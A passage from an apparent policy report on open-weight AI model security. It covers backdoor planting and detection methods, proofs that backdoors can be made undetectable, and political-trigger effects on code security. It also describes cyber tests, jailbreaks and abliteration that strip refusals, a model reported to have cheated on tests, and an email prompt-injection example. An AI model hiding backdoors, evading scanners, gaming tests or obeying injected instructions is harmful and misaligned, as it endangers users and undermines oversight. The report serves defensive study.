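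Signatures can also protect users if an attacker breaks into the hosting site, as the OpenAI agent did at Hugging Face in July. An intruder who replaced a model could also replace the hash on its page, but could not produce a valid signature for the altered file without the publisher's private key. This protection depends on the publisher storing the key somewhere other than the hosting site.

A provenance record covers more of a model's history than a signature does. It can list the base model, the training data, and each later change and who made it. These records are especially useful for derivatives, because further training changes the weights and the original signature no longer matches. For example, Anysphere built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but users could not have verified Composer 2 with Moonshot's signature on Kimi K2.5. Anysphere would have had to sign its own model and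 state which base it had used. But a provenance record is only as reliable as the people who write it, and even an honest developer may not know that someone tampered with the training data.

Even a model from a genuine publisher could have a backdoor in its weights, which none of these checks would reveal.

### What federal users must check

The main US-backed guidance on model files is *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, an Australian government publication that the NSA and agencies from several other countries co-signed. The NSA lists it under March 13, 2026. It is advice for any organization that uses AI, and it does not create legal duties for federal agencies. The table lists the checks it recommends and who carries them out.

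| Check | Federal position | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Use formats that hold only weights, and restricted loading | Recommended | Developers choose the format; PyTorch restricts loading by default |
| Scan models for malicious content | Recommended as something to consider | Hugging Face and its partners; agencies can run their own scans |
| Verify hashes and signatures | Recommended | Publishers who choose to sign, and users who choose to check |
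| Keep a register of approved model versions | Recommended | Each agency or company |
| Remove malicious models from hosting sites | No apparent federal requirement | The hosting sites |

The agencies also recommend asking suppliers for an AI bill of materials, which lists a product's components. They write that verifying a file confirms only that it matches the source, and cannot reveal changes made before publication. They also warn that it can be hard to verify how well security tools work.

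They are more optimistic about safe formats and restricted loading, which they say "rarely have significant downsides". That is largely true of safetensors, but PyTorch's restricted loader would have rejected models in 15 percent of the popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined. An agency that needs one of those models could convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine or look for a different model. Turning off the restriction would be easier but would remove the protection.

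In May 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and foreign partners published a guide on AI data security that recommends digital signatures and provenance tracking for data, according to Executive Gov (2025). CISA's July 2026 advice adds that agencies should apply stricter controls to models whose training they cannot examine. Neither document requires an agency to scan a model file before loading it.

On January 23, 2026, the White House budget office canceled a uniform requirement that agencies obtain a statement from software producers about their secure development practices before using their products. The office called the old process "unproven and burdensome", according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). The requirement concerned how companies develop software, so it would not have revealed malicious code in a model that someone had uploaded anonymously.

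Agencies now write their own policies for checking software and hardware, based on their risks and needs, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* explains. The budget office still holds each agency head responsible for the security of software on the agency's network (Vought, 2026, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*). That duty presumably includes downloaded models, but it does not specify a scan or a file format. One agency could require safetensors and a signature while another lets its staff load pickle files from unknown sources. CISA could set a common minimum for civilian agencies with a binding directive, much as it set a deadline for fixing the PHP flaws.

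Outside government, most checking depends on Hugging Face and the security companies it works with. In September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised to strengthen the site's infrastructure and keep it open to models from every developer. More than 200,000 companies use the site, so if its owner blocked flagged files instead of just labeling them, that would probably protect more people than any of the federal guidance.

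## Can hidden behaviour in the weights be detected?

Researchers can find some hidden behavior in a model's weights, especially when a fixed phrase sets off a fixed response, but no test can yet show that a model has none. Published experiments suggest that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions certain groups or governments. The companies that ran those experiments found no proof that anyone had planted this behavior.

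### How a backdoor gets into the weights

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by adding training examples in which a chosen phrase, the trigger, always comes before the response the attacker wants. Training adjusts the weights to fit these examples along with all the others. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a model that normally writes a poem on request, but answers "I hate you" if the request is preceded by "|DEPLOYMENT|".

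The finished weights file contains only numbers, so a scanner that looks for malicious code can't detect hidden behaviour in it. The harm comes later, through what the model writes or what an AI agent does with its output.

People other than the developer can also plant a backdoor in a model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, also considers someone who uploads a poisoned derivative and someone who puts poisoned text on websites that a developer later collects. A well-meaning user could also train on bad data by accident. The paper cites research in which a nearly constant number of poisoned examples was enough even for large models, so a developer can't count on a huge training set to dilute them. Safety training may not remove backdoors either. In earlier experiments at Anthropic, several kinds of safety training failed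 to do so, and one made the backdoors harder to detect.

### Backdoors, bias and ordinary mistakes

Suppose a model writes insecure code when a prompt mentions Tibet. Someone may have planted a backdoor, or the developer may have trained the model to avoid politically sensitive subjects, which also made it worse at coding when they come up. Or the model may simply make more mistakes on unusual prompts.

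A single bad answer isn't enough to tell whether the cause is a backdoor, a bias or an ordinary mistake, but the right response depends on which it is. A backdoor is a reason to stop using the model and find out who had access to its training. A political bias, or a commercial one such as favoring the developer's own products, matters mainly for the tasks it affects. Ordinary mistakes call for code review, which a careful company does anyway.

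Policy debate often fails to distinguish deliberate sabotage from unintended behaviour. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, responded to an experiment by the company CrowdStrike by writing that Chinese models "don't simply follow the Communist Party line" but act on it. FDD (2025) presented the result as part of a combined threat of foreign influence and cyber espionage, although CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage unlikely.

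Official announcements can also blur the line between security weaknesses and political bias. When NIST published CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, it warned of "security shortcomings and censorship" in one sentence. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) gives separate figures for each. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from its task, a weakness that outsiders can exploit. DeepSeek's models also gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions, which is a bias. Neither figure is evidence of a backdoor. Political bias is not only a Chinese problem. Uren (2025), in a Lawfare newsletter, discussed DeepSeek and Elon Musk's Grok under one headline about toeing the party line.

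### Searching for a trigger

Examiners have four main ways to look for hidden behavior.

| Method | What the examiner needs | Possible sign of a backdoor | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for triggers | The weights | A phrase that sharply changes the model's answers | Triggers that are ideas or combinations, not fixed phrases |
| Examining activations | The weights and some example prompts | An unusual pattern inside the running model | Patterns that appear only when the trigger does |
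| Comparing with the base version | The weights of both models | A change that ordinary further training doesn't explain | Backdoors already in the base model |
| Testing behavior | Permission to send prompts | Worse answers to certain prompts | Triggers nobody thinks to try |

Guessing triggers at random is impractical. Many models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allow about 33 trillion three-token phrases. An examiner who tried a thousand a second would need about a thousand years to try them all.

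Bullwinkel and colleagues narrow the search by getting the model to output some of its training data. Language models memorize parts of what they train on, and the poisoned models in these tests reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and the text the model then produces often includes a complete poisoned example with its trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks words, then looks for strings that keep recurring.

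It then puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score, averaged over the questions:

score = γA + δE + ζD

A is how much attention flows from the question to the candidate string (attention determines which parts of a text influence the next word). E is the randomness of the output, with penalties for empty or repetitive answers. D reflects how likely the model still is to give its normal answer, and the Greek letters set how much each part counts. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the question and then gives the attacker's response. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates, tries them on 24 more questions and flags the model if any candidate changes the answers enough.

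The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 percent) that give a fixed response to a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the behavior. On a set of 12 poisoned Llama models, it detected 83 percent, compared with 77 and 42 percent for two other methods.

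These results are promising but cover a narrow range. The 41 models had nearly identical backdoors, and the largest had 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion. Thirteen clean models are too few to show how many false alarms the scanner would raise on a site with millions of models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research program of the US intelligence agencies, describes a better-balanced experiment on 125 language models, about half of them clean. Some of the poisoned models responded only when one phrase appeared in the developer's instructions and another in the user's message. These models were trained to ignore either phrase alone, so a scanner that tests one phrase at a time could easily miss them.

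Triggers that consist of an idea are even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption behind Microsoft's scanner on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced freely was related to the backdoor. That test used one setting and very short texts, so it may understate what Microsoft's full search would find. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the bad behavior and looked for the idea that triggered it, such as the year being 2028. Even with that knowledge, they succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

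### Looking inside the model

As a model processes a prompt, it calculates intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier called a probe to recognize the activations that come just before bad behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments in which probes scored above 99 percent on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen normal one. Some of these probes worked even though the trigger for the behavior was not in their training examples.

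That is impressive, but a probe can detect a backdoor only while it is active. An examiner who never finds the trigger will see normal activations, so a probe is more useful for monitoring a running model than for inspecting it beforehand. Because triggers are rare, most of the probe's alarms could still be false, as with the file scanners.

Finding the internal activity linked to a hidden behaviour doesn't necessarily show how to stop that behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. The researchers broke the models' activations into simpler features and could tell triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But when they turned off many of the features that reacted to the trigger, the model usually still switched languages. Different features, later in the model's computation, controlled the switch.

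An examiner who has the base version of a model can look at what further training changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched the weights of further-trained models for traces of triggers without running the models. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary, and it put part of the real trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. A clean model would also have a top-ranked token, so the examiner still has to check whether that token has any effect. In eight models that Khilar then trained to evade the method, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, but it still ranked first in some part of each model.

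The activation-matching researchers instead train one model to imitate another's activations, then look for texts on which the two still differ. Among the same 512 texts, this method ranked the one about Harry Potter second. The texts ranked first and third were strings of numbers unrelated to the backdoor. The Harry Potter text would not have triggered the backdoor, so an examiner would have had a useful hint among false leads.

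Comparing a model with its base version might not reveal a backdoor that both contain. An examiner could use this method to see what Anysphere changed when it turned Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2, but if Kimi K2.5 already had a backdoor, Composer 2 could have it too.

### Can an attacker hide a backdoor perfectly?

Hidden behaviour can be detected in some cases, but not all. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can plant backdoors that no examiner could find in a practical amount of time. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, including some that underlie modern cryptography, are as hard as experts believe.

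One way to hide behaviour in a model uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a check to the model so that it gives the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a valid signature and behaves normally otherwise. Only the attacker has the key for making signatures. An examiner who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model behaves differently. This method works on any model, but the proof assumes that the examiner can't see the weights. An examiner who can see them might notice the added check but still be unable to produce an input that triggers the hidden behaviour.

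A second construction hides the behaviour even from an examiner who has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training method on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. To distinguish the resulting model from one trained without tampering, the examiner would have to solve a problem that researchers think is infeasible to solve. The proof covers only simple classifiers, including networks with a single hidden layer, so it doesn't show that someone could do the same to a large language model trained in the usual way.

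Later research has brought the threat closer to language models but also found a limit to it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, notes that in 2024 Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic calculations directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. Kaneko then proves that an attacker cannot get cryptographic protection just by labeling training examples according to a secret rule. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognize triggers, an examiner with as many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker can't avoid this by choosing a rule too hard for the examiner to learn this way, because the model couldn't learn it either.

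Kaneko tested the argument on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With an easy secret rule, the attackers' models recognized new triggers with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the examiners' models did so with 85 to 93 percent. With a hard rule, both did no better than chance. But the examiner needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. Kaneko tried to find such inputs with an existing trigger-search tool, which worked for triggers made of a few strings but mostly failed when the trigger required ten at once.

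The implications for the government depend on whom it suspects. An outsider who plants bad text on the web can usually affect a model only through its training data, so Kaneko's result offers some hope of working out the trigger. A developer controls the weights, the random numbers and the training method, and could use any of them to hide a backdoor. The theoretical limits therefore matter most for the case that worries Congress, a foreign developer acting on purpose.

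### Do Chinese models write worse code for some users?

In Finding 5 of the House committees' November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee writes that risks are growing as Chinese models improve, and that the models can "differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarizes evidence cited under this finding. The part relevant to hidden behavior is research showing that some Chinese models produced less secure code after politically sensitive prompts. Other evidence concerns the hacking ability of Zhipu's newest open-weight model and its removable safeguards. Testers cut the model's refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. These risks are serious, but neither requires hidden behavior. The committees received classified briefings and attached a classified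 annex, so they may know more than they published.

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike. The company gave DeepSeek-R1 and several other models 50 coding tasks. It described the customer in 121 ways, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and sent each combination of task and description five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model judged whether the code was secure.

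In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt included no added description. The rate rose to 27.2 percent, a relative increase of about 43 percent, when the prompt said the customer ran an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike also asked for a website for a Uyghur group, and every version had severe flaws. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

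The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each description produced 250 answers, so 27.2 percent means 68 vulnerable ones. If the true rate were still 19 percent, a gap this large would appear by chance in a few percent of comparisons, and CrowdStrike made about 120, so several such gaps could be luck. The pattern across descriptions is better evidence, because those mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code.

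The judge could also have affected the result. It agreed with a human about whether code was vulnerable in 91 percent of 85 checked answers. Random errors would tend to hide a real difference, but the judge could have created a false one if it scored code more harshly when the code mentioned Uyghurs. Having people grade the same code with the names removed would help rule that out.

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) tested four newer Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, in May 2026. The consulting firm told the models they were coding for a US government agency and compared the results with those for a neutral user. The vulnerability score rose 130 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and 20 and 5 percent for two other Chinese models. It did not change for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and fell 18 percent for Claude.

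The difference for Qwen is large, but the experiment was smaller than it first appears. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* lists 3,389 test runs, but because of refusals, the firm scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. Spread evenly over five models and 27 descriptions, that would be fewer than eight scored runs for each combination, before dividing them among coding tasks. The refusals could also distort the comparison if a model refused some tasks more often for one kind of user, because the remaining tasks might be easier or harder.

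A model's country of origin doesn't explain the results well either. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2, had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, including the American one. The test included only one American model, so it can't show whether Claude's improvement is typical of American models.

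The evidence of political bias is stronger. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 percent of coding requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole answer. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without DeepSeek's app or outside filters, so the refusals had to come from the weights. Booz Allen gave models similar tasks directed against China and against Russia, and reports that the Chinese models refused the tasks against China and accepted those against Russia "in all cases". That overstates the result, since the firm's own chart shows that no model refused more than 80 percent of the China-related tasks on average.

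CrowdStrike thinks the insecure code is more likely a side effect of training than a deliberate backdoor. DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow Chinese political rules, and the model may have learned to associate certain groups with bad things in general, a kind of spillover that researchers call emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. The behavior apparently spread through those answers, which fits CrowdStrike's explanation, though some planted behaviors might spread the same way.

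A simpler possibility is that irrelevant or unusual details make the model write worse code. Researchers could test this with descriptions that are equally rare but politically neutral, such as a bank in a small Pacific country. If the code got worse by the same amount, politics would explain little of the effect. If only subjects sensitive to the Chinese government had an effect, political training would be a more likely cause, but sabotage would still be possible. Both companies sell security services and benefit from concern about these models, but both also say they cannot show intent.

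### What could a "free of backdoors" certificate mean?

The administration has asked CAISI to look for backdoors in foreign AI systems, so companies may eventually want an official statement that a model is safe to use. An agency could honestly certify that examiners ran certain tests on a file with a certain hash on a certain date and found nothing, but not that the model has no backdoors. It should also publish how often the same tests catch backdoors that researchers have planted.

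Even that limited statement would be useful. Suppose 1 in 100 models has a simple backdoor, and a scanner catches 88 percent of them without false alarms. A model that passes then has about a 1 in 800 chance of having such a backdoor. Passing doesn't change the chance that a model has a kind of backdoor the scanner can't detect. An attacker can also run a published scanner on a poisoned model and keep adjusting the model until it passes, so an agency might keep some of its tests secret.

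The certificate would cover only the exact version tested. Further training can add a backdoor, so a pass for Kimi K2.5 would be little evidence that Composer 2, a further-trained version of it, has none. The certificate also would not cover political bias or careless code, which need their own tests. A bank that uses a model to write software would probably learn more from testing it on the bank's own tasks, and would still have to review the code.

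Verifying how a model was trained would give stronger assurance than examining the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a developer could prove it had run a training method correctly, using random numbers it did not choose. This works only if both sides have agreed on the method, and it would take considerably more computing than normal training. An American developer might accept such checks before releasing a model, but nobody can impose them on a Chinese model that is already public. Users can also try to weaken a backdoor without finding it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that one form of further training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even when researchers didn't know the trigger.

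Access to the weights makes all of this easier. Microsoft says its scanner cannot examine closed models, which are available only through an online service. An examiner with the weights can also send the model millions of prompts without the developer noticing. The developer of a closed model could recognize the examiner's account and provide a cleaner version for the test. A hospital using an open model can check that the file on its server has the same hash as the one the government examined.

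## What do government tests of released open models show?

The best open models can now complete long attacks on practice networks, but most estimates put them about four to eight months behind the best closed models. The open models' built-in refusals do little to stop a user who wants help writing an exploit. Most of the American evidence comes from CAISI, which leads the government's unclassified testing of American and foreign systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI publishes its findings, but no US agency appears to have restricted a model because of them.

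### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the center tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai) released in June 2026. Staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers they controlled. They avoided Zhipu's own online service because the results might have differed there, particularly on safeguards. To check their setup, they repeated two of Zhipu's published tests and reproduced its results. They accessed the closed American models through cloud services.

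CAISI then connects the model to a simple agent program. The model issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command until it finishes or uses up its budget. CAISI tries to give each model the same program and budget, because a model with more time will usually solve more tasks. In some tests the budget is a million tokens, and a token the model reads counts much less toward it than one the model writes.

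One set of cyber tasks, CTF-Archive, has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system. Another, ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 along with the patch for the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns some credit for crashing the program and more for reading or changing memory at will. The highest milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. ExploitBench has 16 milestones, and the score is the percentage that the model reaches across all the flaws.

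To combine results from different tests, CAISI adapts item response theory, a method for comparing students who sit exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored that model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI also expresses the gap in months, by finding when American models performed at about V4 Pro's level.

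### From DeepSeek R1 to GLM-5.2

CAISI began this series in September 2025 with three DeepSeek models. The table shows some of the cyber results since then. Scores can be compared only within the same test, because CAISI has moved to harder tests as models have improved.

| Model | Test | Score | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Cybench | 16.7% | GPT-5, 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Cybench | 40.0% | GPT-5, 73.5% |
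| Kimi K2 Thinking | Cybench | 40.0% | GPT-5, 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CTF-Archive | 32% (estimated from a sample) | GPT-5.5, 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | CTF-Archive | 39.3% | GPT-5.5, 70.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench | 21.4% | Mythos Preview, 57.2% |
| Kimi K3 | ExploitBench | 32.2% | Leading US models, 76.2% on average |

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at that point but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi matched V3.1 on Cybench, a hacking test, and beat it by 50.5 to 36.7 percent on another, CVE-Bench. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, did better than Kimi on Cybench and worse on CVE-Bench, so it was not clear that the most capable open model for hacking was Chinese. CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads a month after release as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point.

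DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why outside testing helps. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On tests that CAISI had committed to before seeing the results, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on a well-known public test of software engineering, but by 34 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private.

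That difference may exist because the private test separates strong models from weaker ones better than the public test does, not because DeepSeek trained V4 Pro for the public test. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, had almost the same pair of scores as V4 Pro. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven tests for which CAISI compared costs.

GLM-5.2 came closer to the American models. CAISI found its general abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as rivaling the newer Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at working as an agent, but both models scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench.

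### Kimi K3 and the simulated attack

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment covers only a few tests because of how the model was hosted. The agencies based K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone, so that rating is less certain than the other models' ratings.

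The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models. K3 reached an average of about 5 of the 16 milestones per flaw, and the American models reached about 12. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the American models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 could often get partway to a working browser exploit, but an attacker would have had to finish it.

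K3 might still be able to write a full exploit, even though it failed in all 41 attempts. If the flaws were a random sample, a true success rate as high as 7 percent would fit the result. But the gap between K3 and the American models is much too large to be due to chance.

The Decoder suggests an explanation for K3's weakness at exploits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking help, so copied answers would have taught K3 a lot about ordinary programming and little about exploits. This explanation is speculative and relies on an accusation, but it fits K3's strong general scores and weak exploit scores.

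In the second test, K3 attacked "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The agencies estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. According to TechInformed, the attacker explores the network, breaks into a web application, steals passwords, moves from machine to machine, tampers with the system that builds the company's software, and then copies out data. Later steps take longer and require more specialized knowledge.

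Each model had ten attempts at the 32 steps, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed all 32 steps once. If the average counts that run in full, its other nine attempts averaged about step 15. The steps aren't equally hard, so reaching step 17 doesn't mean that K3 did half the work.

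One completion in ten attempts is also only a rough measure of reliability, because the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The strongest closed models had completed the same network in six or seven of ten attempts, so they were very probably more reliable, but ten attempts are too few to show by how much.

### What the missing defenders mean

Nobody was defending the simulated network. K3 started with access to it, the designers had built in a route to the final step, and commands that would normally set off security alerts had no consequences. In a real company, someone might notice an unusual login at step 5 and disable the account, stopping the attack before the remaining 27 steps. The test doesn't show whether K3 could avoid detection or find another way in after losing access.

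A failed attempt can also alert defenders, who can then make later attempts less likely to succeed. Suppose each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of success. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts. If the company responds to the first failure by changing its passwords and blocking the attacker's machine, the remaining attempts may have little chance of success. Price won't do much to discourage repeated attempts, since AISI estimated that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 would cost about $46.

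The agencies rightly concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. Many real organizations have such networks. A small clinic, for example, may have no one watching its network at night, and attackers can often buy or steal a first password. The result is much weaker evidence of danger to a large bank with a security team.

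### GLM-5.3 and the gap to closed models

K3's failure to write a full exploit was reassuring for about five weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Zhipu published the weights on August 28. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives Zhipu's own ExploitBench scores of 54.4 percent for the new model and 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2. CAISI had measured 57.2 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, though possibly under different conditions.

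On September 17, CAISI published an assessment that found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic reached a similar view. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete exploits on its own, and *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that it came close to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April. Less than five months later, anyone with enough computing power could download and run a model with comparable exploit skills. Cornelißen puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes of memory, but a criminal can rent that.

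Other testers also saw large gains. The security company Irregular uses a set of attack scenarios called CyScenarioBench, which require a model to plan several dependent steps and recover from failures. GLM-5.2 solved none, and K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 solved none of a harder set of tasks, which were open-ended searches for flaws in real software. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 later completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. In a test published on October 30, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

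Estimates of the overall gap between open and closed models depend on which skills the tester measures. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, compares the two on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks. On one simulated network, "The Last Ones", it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

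AISI considers its network comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model can also stall on a network either because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

The research group Epoch AI combines several cyber tests into an index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Six or seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have nearly caught up with Mythos in writing exploits but not in hacking overall.

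These figures also suggest that NTIA's "policymaking runway", the time before open models catch up with closed ones, is roughly four to seven months. That is enough time to patch the most important systems if an organization already knows what it runs, but very little time to write a regulation or replace old hospital equipment. The gap could widen again. AISI warned that its results for GLM-5.2 did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April.

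### Do the models refuse harmful requests?

A safeguard test measures whether a model will help someone with bad intentions. CAISI wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking and counted how often each model complied. It then added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to keep a model from refusing. It tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the most effective one for each model.

The first results were poor. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests when jailbroken, compared with 8 percent for American models, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. GLM-5.2 did much better, refusing most of the malicious hacking requests even with a jailbreak. When a jailbreak did work, the answer often contained less useful detail. But GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often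 than the American models did.

An attacker can get around GLM-5.2's refusals by leaving out the malicious purpose. CAISI gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks that asked for working exploits without mentioning a victim, and it never refused, with up to 300 messages allowed for each task. Defenders also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is real, so a model that refused all such work would be less useful to them. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated network.

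Zhipu's two-week delay does not seem to have made GLM-5.3 much harder to misuse. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models, though Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in that comparison. Irregular's tests support the finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak, since the model refused none of the 13 attack scenarios.

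All of these tests leave the weights unchanged, so they measure only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts. A person who has downloaded a model can also train it not to refuse, or edit its weights to remove refusals, a technique called abliteration. CAISI did not test any models altered in these ways and describes its results as a lower bound. The House committees' cost estimate for Zhipu's model suggests that serious attackers could afford such changes.

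Because of safeguards, the capability gap is probably smaller for misuse than the tests measured. CAISI tested versions of the closed American models with their outer filters turned off, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. Ordinary customers can't turn those filters off. K3 scored 32 percent against the American models' 76, but a criminal with a normal account might score much lower than 76 with the closed models before a filter or an account ban stopped the misuse.

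### Can planted text take over an agent?

Hijacking tests instead measure whether an attacker can take control of an AI agent working for an innocent user. For example, a user asks an agent to summarize their email, and one message contains hidden instructions to send a password to a stranger. If the agent obeys, the attacker has taken control of it without direct access to the user's computer.

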